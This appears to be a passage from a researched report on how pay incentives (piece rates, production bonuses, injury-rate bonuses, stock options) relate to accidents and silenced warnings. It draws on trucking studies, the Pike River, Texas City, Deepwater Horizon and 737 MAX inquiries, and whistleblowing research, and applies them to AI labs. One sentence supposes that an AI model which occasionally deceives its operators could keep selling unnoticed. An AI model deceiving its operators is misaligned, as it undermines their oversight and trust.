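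Ryley and Belzer (2023), in *Compensation and crash incidence*, compared the pay that about 100 US trucking companies offered new drivers in 2018 with each company's crashes. Higher pay went with fewer crashes up to about 43 cents per mile, but with more crashes above that rate. They suspect this odd reversal occurs because companies whose drivers wait a lot offer a higher mileage rate to make up for it, which also increases the pay a driver loses with each delay.

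They could not check this because their contract with the data's supplier barred them from surveying the companies. Belzer and colleagues had been able to ask about unpaid time for the 1998 edition of the same data. When they included it in their analysis, higher mileage pay was associated with fewer crashes throughout, and more unpaid time was strongly associated with more crashes. A 10% increase in total compensation corresponded to a 9.2% lower crash rate.

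Both analyses compare companies, and a company that pays well may also train its drivers well or buy better trucks. The 2018 sample is small, covers only pay offered to new hires, and lacks a measure of drivers' average experience.

The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General also linked delays to crashes, estimating in 2018 that each extra 15 minutes of waiting raises crash risk by about 6%. The National Academies committee found serious faults in that estimate. The analysis used waiting times from only 28 companies, included parcel carriers with many local drivers and did not control for company size, although larger companies have fewer crashes. The evidence that long days are themselves dangerous is better. Researchers using instruments installed in trucks found that the risk of near-misses and other safety-critical events rose with total hours worked when drivers combined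 driving with several hours of other work.

To enforce limits on driving hours, US rules have since December 2017 required most long-distance trucks to carry an electronic device that records driving time. The share of roadside inspections that found a breach of the hours limits fell from 1.17% to 0.77%, but speeding violations rose. The rule made it harder to earn more by driving longer, but drivers paid by the mile could still earn more per day by driving faster. Drivers can also record waiting time as off duty, which keeps the log legal and leaves them more hours to drive.

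### Newer trucking studies

More recent work has used larger samples and found a weaker link. Ryley and Belzer's *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* (2024) found that companies operating within a single US state had fewer crashes where truck drivers earned more relative to local household incomes. Pay that was 10% higher was associated with 2% fewer crashes. The study used typical driver earnings for each area rather than what each company paid, which may hide part of the relationship.

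Ryley, Conner and Belzer then studied more than 40,000 companies. The link between higher pay and fewer crashes weakened when jobs were scarce or companies faced rising costs, according to Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*. When jobs are scarce, drivers may already be so keen to keep theirs that better pay makes little difference.

From 2020 to 2022, South Korea set minimum rates for drivers hauling shipping containers and cement. Baek, Jeong, Liem and Kim surveyed the drivers, who reported more rest, fewer excessive hours and less pressure. The effect on crashes remains unclear because the pandemic began just as the policy did, and the government's traffic data did not match the groups the policy covered.

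The National Academies committee concluded that the available data don't allow a meaningful comparison of mileage and hourly pay, largely because almost every long-distance truckload driver is on some kind of piece rate. It also found no convincing evidence that the method or level of pay causes fatigue, though the data are too limited to rule out an effect. But the committee's own analysis of 1,365 companies over 14 years suggests that pay is far from the whole explanation for violations and crashes. Larger companies had fewer of both, even though they also pay by the mile and lose drivers faster. Some of them may manage safety better.

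### Why nuclear plants may be different

The economist Catherine Hausman's study of US nuclear plants is an important counterexample. Electric utilities sold many of their reactors to companies with a stronger incentive to profit from them, and safety did not get worse.

A likely reason is that output and safety are complements in a nuclear plant. A reactor is very expensive to build and earns money only while it runs. A worn pump or faulty valve can force it to shut down, so the owner loses revenue long before the fault could cause a disaster. Regulators strengthen this connection because they can keep a plant closed until its owner fixes a problem.

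A driver who skips a rest break usually arrives sooner, but a plant manager who skips maintenance may soon have no electricity to sell. Profit still gives an owner little reason to pay for precautions against the rarest accidents, though, and meltdowns are too infrequent for any study to compare their rates before and after a plant is sold. The result also concerns company incentives, so it doesn't show what would happen if a plant paid its maintenance crew a bonus for restarting the reactor early.

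### Sorting, danger money and missing injuries

People who don't mind risk are more willing to accept an uncertain income, and may also take more chances with a saw or a truck. If they choose piece-rate jobs more often, a simple comparison of accident rates between piece-rate and other workers will exaggerate the effect of the pay. This sorting can also work the other way. People who can work fast without getting hurt gain the most from a piece rate, so such jobs may attract unusually safe workers. Bender and colleagues could not tell which tendency was stronger. Artz and Heywood's results suggest that sorting is not the whole explanation, at least for manual workers.

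Whether piece rates attract reckless workers or lead careful ones to cut corners affects an employer's remedy more than its accident rate. A company that attracts reckless people will have more accidents even if nobody changes their behaviour. Better hiring could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Workers may also know about the danger and accept it for extra pay, which economists call a compensating differential. In the European survey, piece-rate workers ranked about half a step higher on a ten-step earnings scale than similar workers, and Bender and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may compensate for the risk of injury. If so, a higher injury rate doesn't prove that piece rates leave workers worse off. This argument applies only when the person who takes the risk also receives the money, so it doesn't cover a driver hit by a tired trucker.

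The true effect could be larger than these studies suggest, because some injuries are missing from the data. The European survey covered only people who were still working, so it left out anyone whom an accident had killed or disabled. Injured piece-rate workers also lose money if they stop to see a nurse or stay at home. Albæk and colleagues note that performance pay can therefore reduce absence even when it harms health, which makes sick days a poor measure of injury. Bonuses for a clean safety record are another reason to hide injuries. Crash records are harder to falsify, since US companies' official counts include any crash in which someone dies, someone needs treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle is towed.

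### What carries over to salaried engineers

An AI engineer has no piece rate and little chance of getting hurt at work. The European estimate for non-manual workers, 1.4 percentage points, seems the closest comparison, but it measures whether office and sales staff injure themselves, so it provides almost no evidence about whether they do careless work that injures someone else.

The more useful finding is that piece rates were more strongly linked to injury among manual workers who had more freedom over how they divided their day, even though they risked being hurt themselves. Engineers usually have a good deal of that freedom, and a manager may not notice if a test is less thorough than it should be. An engineer whose mistakes harm users isn't restrained by fear of injury, so she might respond more strongly to the same incentive. This is an inference from physical work, and her professional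 pride or fear of blame could outweigh the incentive.

The comparison also depends on the form of pay. A bonus for launching by a set date resembles a piece rate because the money depends on finishing a specific piece of work. Company stock is closer to profit-sharing, which was not associated with more injuries in Europe. These studies therefore give more reason to worry about launch bonuses than about stock, at least for the effort effect.

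Higher pay may have made trucking safer, but it probably won't protect safety at an AI lab in the same way. A driver on a low rate may need to drive another ten hours to cover the rent, and a raise lets him work less. A well-paid engineer is less likely to be working late for that reason. She would still lose a high salary if she were fired, which could make her more careful about mistakes her employer would punish, but also less willing to annoy the people who decide whether she keeps her job.

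Unpaid waiting is a closer parallel to work at an AI lab. If an engineer's bonus or promotion depends on launches, a week spent investigating a strange test result brings her no nearer to the reward, just as a week parked at a warehouse earns a driver nothing. She loses less than the driver because she still receives her salary. The rise in speeding also suggests that if a lab requires a set number of test runs but keeps the same deadline, staff may spend less time reading the results.

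Nuclear plants are a good guide to AI development only where an unsafe model also fails commercially. Developers have a reason to fix a model that crashes or insults customers, because it quickly loses them money, but a model that occasionally deceives its operators could keep selling well as long as nobody notices.

Statistics on AI accidents cannot yet show how large any of these effects are. The European sample included nearly 3,000 people with an injury, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The failures that most worry AI researchers are too rare for such a comparison, so a study would have to use records of the work itself.

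This evidence measures accidents and violations, not whether incentive pay makes people withhold concerns. The closest evidence on that question is a survey of US commercial drivers by Lemke and colleagues (2021). Drivers who had at some point told a supervisor they were too tired to drive had less than half the odds of other drivers of breaking the limits on working hours. Speaking up may have got them some rest, or they may have been more careful drivers with more approachable bosses. The survey does not show whether a different kind of pay would have led more drivers to say they were tired.

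## What role did bonuses play in major disasters, and do safety bonuses help?

Explosions and plane crashes are too rare to study with the kind of statistics that link piece rates to injuries. After a disaster, official investigators can read a company's emails and bonus plans and question the people who received the warnings. They did this after explosions at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Pike River offered staff a production bonus with a deadline. BP and the owner of the Deepwater Horizon based bonuses mostly on costs or financial results, with a smaller part based on low injury rates. At Boeing, the evidence concerns a production schedule rather than a bonus.

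### Pike River: a bonus that shrank every week

Pike River Coal planned to cut coal with a high-pressure water jet, a method called hydro mining. It suits thick, steep seams but releases large amounts of methane, which can explode when it mixes with air. The company told investors in 2007 that hydro mining would start in early 2009. By early 2010 the date had slipped to July at the earliest, and in June the company forecast a cash shortfall of $5.8 million.

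The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy's *Hydro mining* describes a staff bonus that Pike River's board approved in July 2010. The bonus was $13,000 if the mine produced 1,000 tonnes of coal by the new hydro mining method and dug 630 metres of roadway by 3 September. After that date it fell each week, reaching $10,000 for 24 September. The board's chair, John Dow, emailed fellow directors that the bonus was worth paying to keep the company's short-term credibility with the market. He later told the commission that workers had been missing shifts and neglecting vehicles, and that the bonus was meant to make them more thoughtful. The board had not considered how the bonus might affect safety.

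Several people had warned that the mine was not ready. Masaoki Nishioka, who had more than 40 years' experience of hydro mining and came to help with the start-up, thought the ventilation would be too weak until a new main fan was running. In August, a month before the start, an insurance assessor wrote to the company about the lack of formal risk assessments. A readiness review that month listed 15 top-priority actions, including plans for ventilation and gas monitoring.

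Hydro mining began on 19 September, two weeks before engineers started commissioning the main fan. In the days before the 24 September deadline, methane in the tunnel that carried air out of the mine twice reached explosive levels. Nishioka recommended stopping until the fan worked, but the crews made what he called a "strenuous effort" to reach 1,000 tonnes by midnight on the 24th. On 1 October, after staff had earned the bonus, the company agreed to stop hydro mining until the fan was running the following week.

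The timing suggests that the bonus delayed a safety measure, since managers rejected Nishioka's advice while the bonus was at stake and accepted it afterwards. But they may also have changed their minds because the gas problems had kept recurring, which strengthened the case for stopping, and because stopping cost less once the fan was only days away.

The design of the bonus also matters. The bonus fell by $3,000 over three weeks, so missing a deadline by a day probably cost each worker about $1,000 rather than the whole amount. This tempted the crews less than an all-or-nothing bonus would have on its last day, but it gave them a new reason to hurry every week.

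The mine exploded on 19 November, eight weeks after the $10,000 deadline, and 29 men died. Mining Monthly quotes the commission's finding that workers and their supervisors had reported excess methane for months, including 21 reports of explosive levels in the last 48 days. Staff had earned the bonus before those 48 days began, so the company was able to ignore warnings even with no bonus pending. Managers failed to act although people underground reported the gas until the morning of the explosion, so the danger was not hidden by workers' silence.

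The commission criticised the board for allowing hydro mining to start without robust ventilation, for not addressing the risk that a bonus would lead people to put production ahead of safety, and for offering the bonus before anyone had confirmed that the mine's systems were ready. It also noted that production bonuses are common in coal mining. Pike River's bonus was especially risky because the company already knew about its faulty equipment, poor ventilation and inexperienced crews.

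World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reports that the commission blamed the disaster more broadly on the drive to produce coal before the mine was ready, directors and executives who gave too little attention to safety, and a government regulator without the focus or capacity to intervene. The bonus came from that drive to produce coal. Even without the bonus, a company short of cash and behind on its promises to investors would have pressed its staff to hurry.

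### Texas City: paying for a low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Managers had put occupied trailers dangerously close to the unit.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that half of the refinery's bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. Managers' pay also depended partly on performance contracts, which gave the most weight to financial results and cost cuts and usually less than 20% to health, safety and environmental measures. The contracts measured injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety.

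An earlier version of the bonus formula had included a process-safety measure, the share of safety fixes to equipment and procedures, identified in audits and investigations, that the refinery completed on time. The target was 90%. The refinery achieved 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and its process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the measure was dropped from the formula. This fits the multitask problem, although heavy pressure to cut costs over the same period could also explain some or all of the fall.

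Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but in July 2004 the refinery told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the best ever. Three workers died in accidents that year, yet BP increased the site's bonuses. The refinery's manager said supervisors' safety efforts had persuaded a senior executive to raise everyone's scores.

BP had received many general warnings. A 2002 study raised serious concerns about the potential for a major accident after more than 80 releases of oil or gas in two years. In late 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and found exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

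More specific warnings often went unreported. In the previous five years, operators had filled the tower above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and none of them reported it. A BP team investigating a 2004 fire wrote that the workplace's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes" and that staff were not encouraged to bring bad news.

This comes closer to showing the silence effect than anything at Pike River, but it does not prove it. The team's phrase could refer to discipline as much as to money, and the refinery's 2005 plan said that staff did not report incidents because they feared the consequences. Operators who had overfilled the tower many times without harm may also have stopped seeing overfilling as dangerous, and so had no concern to withhold.

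The Telos consultants suggested that managers gave priority to preventing injuries because an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while a failure caused by postponed maintenance might happen under someone else. Annual bonuses make this worse, because a manager can collect one for saving money long before anyone discovers the harm it caused.

The investigators listed the BP board's poor oversight of safety first among the root causes. They also blamed senior executives for inadequate control of major hazards, weak leadership and spending too little on preventing accidents. They included incentives under inadequate hazard control because BP measured and rewarded personal safety without giving process safety the same emphasis. They blamed the refinery's managers for discouraging bad news, unsafe equipment design and poor supervision of the start-up. BP disputed part of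 this account. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a company spokesman said BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause.

### Deepwater Horizon: bonuses after eleven deaths

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17. BP had hired the rig from Transocean, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examines how both companies rewarded their managers.

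Transocean's senior managers earned 70% of their bonus for financial performance, 20% for safety and 10% for new rigs. The safety part combined the injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt someone, and a count of dropped objects heavy enough to cause serious harm. None of these measured whether crews kept wells under control. Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had made a similar criticism of the company's safety indicators seven months before the blowout, telling colleagues that the indicators merely counted incidents and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

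Transocean's bonus formula set its executives' safety payment for 2010 at 115% of the target, despite the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon rig that year. Because of the deaths, a board committee then reduced the injury-rate part to zero, which cut the safety payment to 67.4% of the target. Transocean still called 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

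BP's performance contracts for staff connected to the well included injury rates and compliance goals such as completing training, but no ongoing goals for process safety. A former vice president of drilling described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009 while his production targets rose. The vice president at the time of the accident also had cost-cutting targets, and cuts reduced the 2009 operating budget by about 10%. However, the former vice president told investigators that he had tried to keep managers from pressing the rig's leaders about cost and time, so the pressure from executives' targets may not have fully reached the rig.

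On the day of the accident, the crew had conflicting pressure readings from two pipes in the well. Investigators found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If the crew sincerely believed that the well was sealed, the warning could have gone unheeded without anyone keeping quiet. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted when presenting its early findings that executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to praise its workers for having no injuries that led to missed work.

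The investigators treated bonuses as one organisational weakness among many. According to OHS Insider, the others included poor planning for human error, a lack of process-safety indicators and boards that took too little interest in major hazards. Another federal report, summarised by PBS, cited poor communication and "overall complacency" on the rig. The blowout preventer, a large valve meant to close the well in an emergency, also failed. The evidence about pay mainly concerns executives and onshore managers and does not connect any particular decision on the rig to a bonus.

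### The 737 MAX: countdown clocks

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It entered service in 2017 and then had two fatal crashes, both linked to an automated flight-control system. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that financial pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing the production line, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

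Managers put up countdown clocks to remind staff of the deadlines. Boeing also got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the system out of the pilots' manual and training materials. Roll Call's *House committee* (2020) describes this as part of a wider effort to save money by ensuring pilots would not need extra training.

The clocks are evidence of a deadline, but the committee's main findings are not about how Boeing paid its engineers. A deadline can create pressure without a bonus, so the case supports a warning about schedules more than a warning about pay.

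Several Boeing engineers and test pilots raised concerns about the system, but the company never fixed the problems, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. Others may have kept their doubts to themselves, but the known warnings failed because Boeing did not act on them.

The House Transportation Committee's announcement of the report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report, written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, also includes production pressure as a major finding, but that summary of the causes omits it.

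### Why inquiries are weak evidence of cause

Each of these inquiries started from a disaster, so it could establish whether the company paid a bonus, but not whether companies that pay bonuses have more disasters. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 mines pay production bonuses and five of the 100 have a disaster. Even if bonuses make no difference, about four of the five disasters will be at mines that pay them. Investigators at those four will find a bonus, hurried staff and warnings that managers ignored. If all five disasters happened at mines with bonuses, that would still be weak evidence that bonuses increase the risk, because chance alone would produce the same result about one time in three.

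Similar incentives also exist at sites that have not had disasters. Other coal mines paid production bonuses, and regulators who audited North Sea drilling in 2012 and 2013 found that penalties for slow work were common. The regulators worried that companies had not considered how the penalties might affect a driller's decisions about safety, but the penalties were not evidence that a blowout was about to happen.

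The same caution applies to low injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report lists several sites that looked safe before or even during a major failure. Workers at a Phillips chemical plant had gone several million hours without a lost-time injury when explosions killed 23 of them in 1989. Citgo's refinery in Corpus Christi won a national safety award for its low injury rate in 2009, the year it had a major fire and released dangerous hydrofluoric acid. These cases show that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee process safety, but not that it makes an explosion more likely, because the list leaves out sites with low injury rates that never had one.

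A bonus and a disaster can also share a cause. Pike River's board introduced its bonus because the mine was late and short of money, and both problems would have encouraged haste even without a bonus. Hindsight also makes a bonus's role harder to judge, because investigators know which warning came true, but the managers who ignored it may have heard dozens of others that came to nothing.

Inquiries are better at showing how an incentive could have caused harm than at showing that it did. Their most useful evidence comes from comparing the same workplace under different incentives. At Texas City, the completion of safety actions fell after it stopped counting towards the bonus, and at Pike River, managers agreed to stop mining only after staff had earned their bonus. Each is a single case with other possible explanations, but both are more informative than the fact that a bonus existed before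 a disaster. Both cases concern neglected or postponed safety work, and none of the four inquiries offers comparably good evidence that a bonus made someone withhold a concern.

### Do bonuses for low injury rates work?

BP and Transocean did pay for safety, but they measured it mostly by counting injuries. Many employers do the same. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed manufacturers in 2010, and its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimates that 22% had rate-based programmes, which reward workers for few or no reported injuries. About 14% had behaviour-based programmes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. Some had both.

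Customers may encourage rate-based programmes, since some ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before signing a contract. Among manufacturers that had received such a request, 38% had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of other manufacturers that did contract work. A low rate can help win business, so an employer may want one whether or not the work becomes safer.

A bonus for avoiding injuries could plausibly improve personal safety, because workers who would lose $100 if anyone got hurt have a reason to wear their gloves, clear up spills and stop colleagues from taking risks. But there is little evidence that it does. GAO found only six relevant US studies published between 2001 and 2011, all with limitations. Three reported fewer injuries under safety incentives. Two of these combined rate-based and behaviour-based programmes, so it's unclear which kind worked. The third, a 2002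 study by Hinze, examined each kind separately and found fewer injuries with behaviour-based programmes but no effect from rate-based ones.

Even a real fall in the recorded rate is hard to interpret, because workers can lower it by having fewer accidents or by reporting fewer of them. Suppose each member of a 20-person team will receive $100 if nobody reports an injury this year. In December, one of them sprains her wrist. Reporting it would cost her $100 and her colleagues a total of $1,900. She can probably hide a sprain, and some of her colleagues may prefer that she does.

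Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed described this problem. They expected the most under-reporting where the reward is large, the injury is minor and a whole team stands to lose. Two of the six studies tested whether incentive programmes affect reporting, one looking at rate-based programmes among nurses and the other at behaviour-based programmes. Neither found a link, but both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting, which may differ from what they did. Researchers seldom have access to medical records, so they cannot easily find injuries that workers hid.

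There is somewhat better evidence that workers hide injuries when reporting them could have unwelcome consequences. Morantz and Mas (2008) studied a large retail chain that tested employees for drugs after accidents. According to GAO, they found signs that testing discouraged employees from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. This makes the experts' concern about bonuses more credible, though it does not establish that bonuses have the same effect.

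A bonus for a low injury count gives workers a more direct reason to keep quiet than a production bonus does. Reporting an injury can cost them the bonus even if work continues, whereas under a production bonus, reporting a problem costs them money only if it slows the work.

Pay may matter less than how managers respond to safety concerns. Three of the four studies in GAO's review that examined safety culture and the reporting of injuries or accidents found that a strong culture made reporting more likely. GAO concluded that an employer's general approach to safety influences workers more than any single programme. However, most of these studies compared workplaces rather than testing a change, and employers that encourage reporting may differ in many other ways.

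An injury bonus can do harm even when everyone reports injuries honestly. At Texas City, senior executives considered intervening further before the explosion but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The rates were accurate for everyday injuries, but BP's leaders treated them as evidence about the safety of the whole refinery.

### What US rules allow

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long been wary of bonuses for low injury counts. By 2012, employers that used them could not join a program that exempted model workplaces from routine inspections. OSHA preferred rewards for identifying hazards or helping to investigate accidents. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of OSHA's examples, such as T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when the whole company finishes its safety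 training.

In 2016 OSHA issued a broader rule against punishing workers who report injuries. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), the rule's introduction suggested that safety-incentive programmes were generally suspect. Employers could reasonably have concluded that offering an ordinary prize for an injury-free month might be illegal.

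OSHA relaxed this position in an October 2018 memo. Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018) quotes the main passages. Under the memo, employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards and near-misses. They may also pay bonuses for low injury rates, as long as they do not run the scheme in a way that discourages reporting.

That condition is hard to apply, because any prize for an injury-free month gives an injured worker some reason to say nothing. In practice, an employer has to keep the prize small or do enough in other ways to make workers comfortable reporting injuries. Because the policy deals with reports of injuries and illnesses, an employer could follow it perfectly and still pay managers nothing for preventing an explosion.

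### Paying people to find and fix hazards

Rewarding people for reporting and repairing hazards reverses the incentive to hide them, because a worker gains by reporting a leaking valve and a manager gains by having it fixed. The Texas City refinery provides some support for this, since it met its target for completing safety actions while that target still counted towards bonuses.

But a completion rate doesn't measure the quality of the work. In its plan for 2005, the refinery noted that its process-safety actions were inconsistent and sometimes poor. If a bonus depends on completing 90% of the list, managers can do the easy jobs first, put fewer difficult ones on the list, or count a repair as finished before anyone has tested it.

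Rewarding the number of reports has a similar weakness. Transocean required everyone on the Deepwater Horizon to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Crew members told reviewers that the quota produced pointless observations and made genuine concerns harder to notice, while safety meetings focused on how many cards people had written. Some workers were reluctant to report colleagues because they had seen people lose their jobs over a bad card. The cards also favoured easily visible faults, such as missing safety glasses. This was a quota rather than a bonus, but paying for each card would give people even more reason to write pointless ones.

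Texas City had a similar programme. In 2004 its staff recorded 48,000 observations of safe and unsafe behaviour, but the programme did not usually examine the refinery's safety systems. The following year operators started up the unit with a faulty level gauge. More reports help only if they cover the important hazards and someone competent reads them.

For process safety, the oil industry now has a standard that divides warning signs into four tiers:

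| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious releases of dangerous material | A leak that causes a death or a large fire |
| 2 | Less serious releases | A small leak that injures nobody |
| 3 | Occasions when a safety system has to act | A relief valve opens because pressure is too high |
| 4 | How well people maintain the safeguards | Staff complete an inspection on time |

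The Chemical Safety Board had recommended such a standard after Texas City, and the American Petroleum Institute published it in the same month as the Deepwater Horizon accident. Events in the first two tiers are hard to hide but often too rare to base a yearly bonus on. The lower tiers provide much more information about one site in one year but are easier to manipulate, like the training count in Hopkins's example.

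The size of the reward also matters. Under the weights at Texas City, a $10,000 bonus would include $5,000 for cost and $1,000 for safety. Postponing a repair would earn an employee $500 if it raised the cost score by a tenth of its range, and the safety score would have to fall by half of its range to cancel that gain. A better measure of safety than the injury rate would therefore have had limited effect while cost carried five times as much weight as safety.

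At an AI lab, a bonus for a launch without safety incidents would give the engineer who saw four bad test runs another reason to dismiss them as noise. A bonus for finding faults would reward her for reporting them. But if the lab paid for every report, her colleagues could file dozens of trivial ones, and hers could be overlooked. The lab could avoid this by paying only for faults that someone outside the launch team had confirmed.

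Paying an engineer to report safety concerns would not be enough if the people in charge of the launch could ignore her without consequence. Workers at Pike River and engineers at Boeing raised concerns, but their managers did not fix the problems. A bonus for fixing problems would have to go to the managers who decide whether to stop work, and be large enough to compete with what they earn for finishing on time.

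## Does owning company stock keep employees quiet?

Company stock gives an engineer a stake in the share price for years, whereas a launch bonus stops mattering after the launch. If news that a model is unsafe would lower the share price, she loses money when people take her warning seriously. She may also forfeit unvested stock if she loses her job for raising the concern.

### What the engineer stands to gain and lose

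Suppose the engineer with four bad test runs is deciding whether to report them. Let V be the most she would pay to be certain that the company acts on her warning. It reflects how much she cares about the harm and how likely she thinks the fault is real. If p is the chance that her managers heed her, speaking up is worth p·V to her, plus any reward R for reporting. She comes out ahead by speaking if

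p·V + R > d·U + p·f·S + C

On the right, d is how much speaking up raises her chance of losing her job, and U is the value of her unvested equity. S is the value of all her shares, and f is the fraction by which their price would fall if the company acted on her warning. C measures the social consequences for her, such as the anger of colleagues whose launch she has delayed.

In an invented example, the engineer has $5 million in shares, $3 million of them unvested. Speaking up raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, so her expected loss is 10% × $3 million, or $300,000. She also has a 20% chance of being heeded, in which case the share price would fall by 5%. That adds an expected loss of 20% × 5% × $5 million, or $50,000. (The two losses overlap slightly, because a lower share price doesn't affect her on shares she has already forfeited.) If there is no reward and no social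 penalty, she speaks up only if p·V is more than $350,000. With p at 20%, V has to be above $1.75 million, which is over a third of the value of her shares.

The table shows how the result changes if she receives the same $5 million in other forms.

| Form of the $5 million | Expected loss from dismissal | Expected loss from a lower share price | V needed before she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, $3 million unvested | $300,000 | $50,000 | $1.75 million |
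| Shares, all vested | $0 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Cash, $3 million of it deferred and lost if she leaves | $300,000 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Cash she already has | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Faster vesting removes the larger loss, but the engineer still loses money if the price of her shares falls. Only cash pay removes that second loss. She could sell her vested shares, but she would need a buyer, and selling because she knows about a hidden fault may be illegal insider trading. Deferred cash protects her from the share price but gives her as much to lose from dismissal as unvested stock does. The table leaves out salary, which even the engineer in the bottom row would lose until she found another job.

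Options can make the loss from a fall in share price proportionally much larger. If an engineer has options to buy shares at $100 and the shares trade at $110, a 5% fall in the share price cuts her gain per share from $10 to $4.50, a loss of more than half.

### Options at companies that misreported their accounts

The best-known study of whether stock keeps employees quiet is about accounting fraud. False accounts hold up the share price, so an employee who exposes them can expect the price to drop. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined the stock options that companies granted to employees below the senior executives. Their sample was 784 cases at 663 companies (Columbia Business School, 2016), drawn from shareholder lawsuits alleging misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared these with companies that faced no such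 allegation, taken from a database of executive pay.

Posner (2016) reports that companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The accused companies had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began, and they granted 1.67% after it became public. Because they were already more generous than the others before the misreporting, it probably does not explain most of the gap.

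The study also compared accused companies with and without a whistleblower. During the violation period, companies without a whistleblower granted options on 2.44% of their shares, while companies with one granted 1.37%. Employees at companies without a whistleblower also held more options from earlier years, 6.14% of shares against 3.47%. This pattern would be expected if options discourage whistleblowing, since employees with more options lose more when the share price falls. But Morris (2017) notes in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* that only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower. The contrast therefore depends on roughly 65 companies with a whistleblower.

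Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to stay quiet, but they called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe anyone's motives. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found it puzzling in several respects. For one thing, few employees are likely to know about a fraud, and giving options to the whole workforce is an expensive way to silence those few.

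A cash shortage or overvalued shares could also explain the extra options. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options to save money, and may also falsify its accounts to hide the shortage. Or its shares may be overvalued, which makes options a cheap way to pay people and gives managers a reason to invent profits that justify the price. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found a related pattern. When ordinary employees' option pay rose, companies did more to steer their reported profits, mainly by changing real business decisions rather than accounting entries. They tested both explanations, and neither accounted for the link.

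That result makes the two alternatives less convincing, but it does not show that options stopped anyone from blowing the whistle. Employees at the companies without whistleblowers may have been optimists who were drawn to options and never suspected fraud. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. If options silence employees very effectively, the sample is missing the companies where they worked best, and the study understates the effect.

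Reporting a safety concern may lower the share price less than exposing fraud does. When an employee exposes false profits, investors learn that the company earns less than they thought. An engineer who reports a fault to her own managers may cause only a two-week delay that investors never hear about. Her shares should then lose little value, and the risk of being fired should deter her more than that loss.

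### Vesting and the cost of losing a job

Call and colleagues could not see when each employee's options would vest. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment that varied this, with 211 participants who had received options at work. Each participant read about a manager who discovers that a superior is falsifying the accounts. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. Depending on the version, the first quarter of them vests the next day or in four years, and they allow the manager to buy shares at $20 or $40, when the shares trade at $30. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

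Participants were most willing to report when their options were valuable and about to vest, with an average of 6.04. The next highest average, 5.80, came from those whose options were worthless at the current price and four years from vesting. These results do not fit the prediction that people with the most at stake keep quietest. The researchers suggest that someone with valuable options may want to stop the damage to the company quickly, or may plan to sell before reporting. Among participants who would be able to sell, 65% said they would do so on discovering the fraud, and most recognised that this was insider trading.

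The experiment also found no significant difference between option holders, who averaged 5.69, and a comparison group without options, who averaged 5.85. That is evidence against a large general effect of options, but an anonymous hotline removes much of the fear of dismissal, which was the biggest loss in the engineer's example. People may also find it easier to report an imaginary fraud than a real one.

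*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes another experiment, comparing managers paid in stock they were restricted from selling with managers paid in unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report when large rewards for whistleblowing were available, but less likely without those rewards. A manager who cannot sell her stock cannot avoid the fall in price that her report may cause, so she may need compensation before she will speak up.

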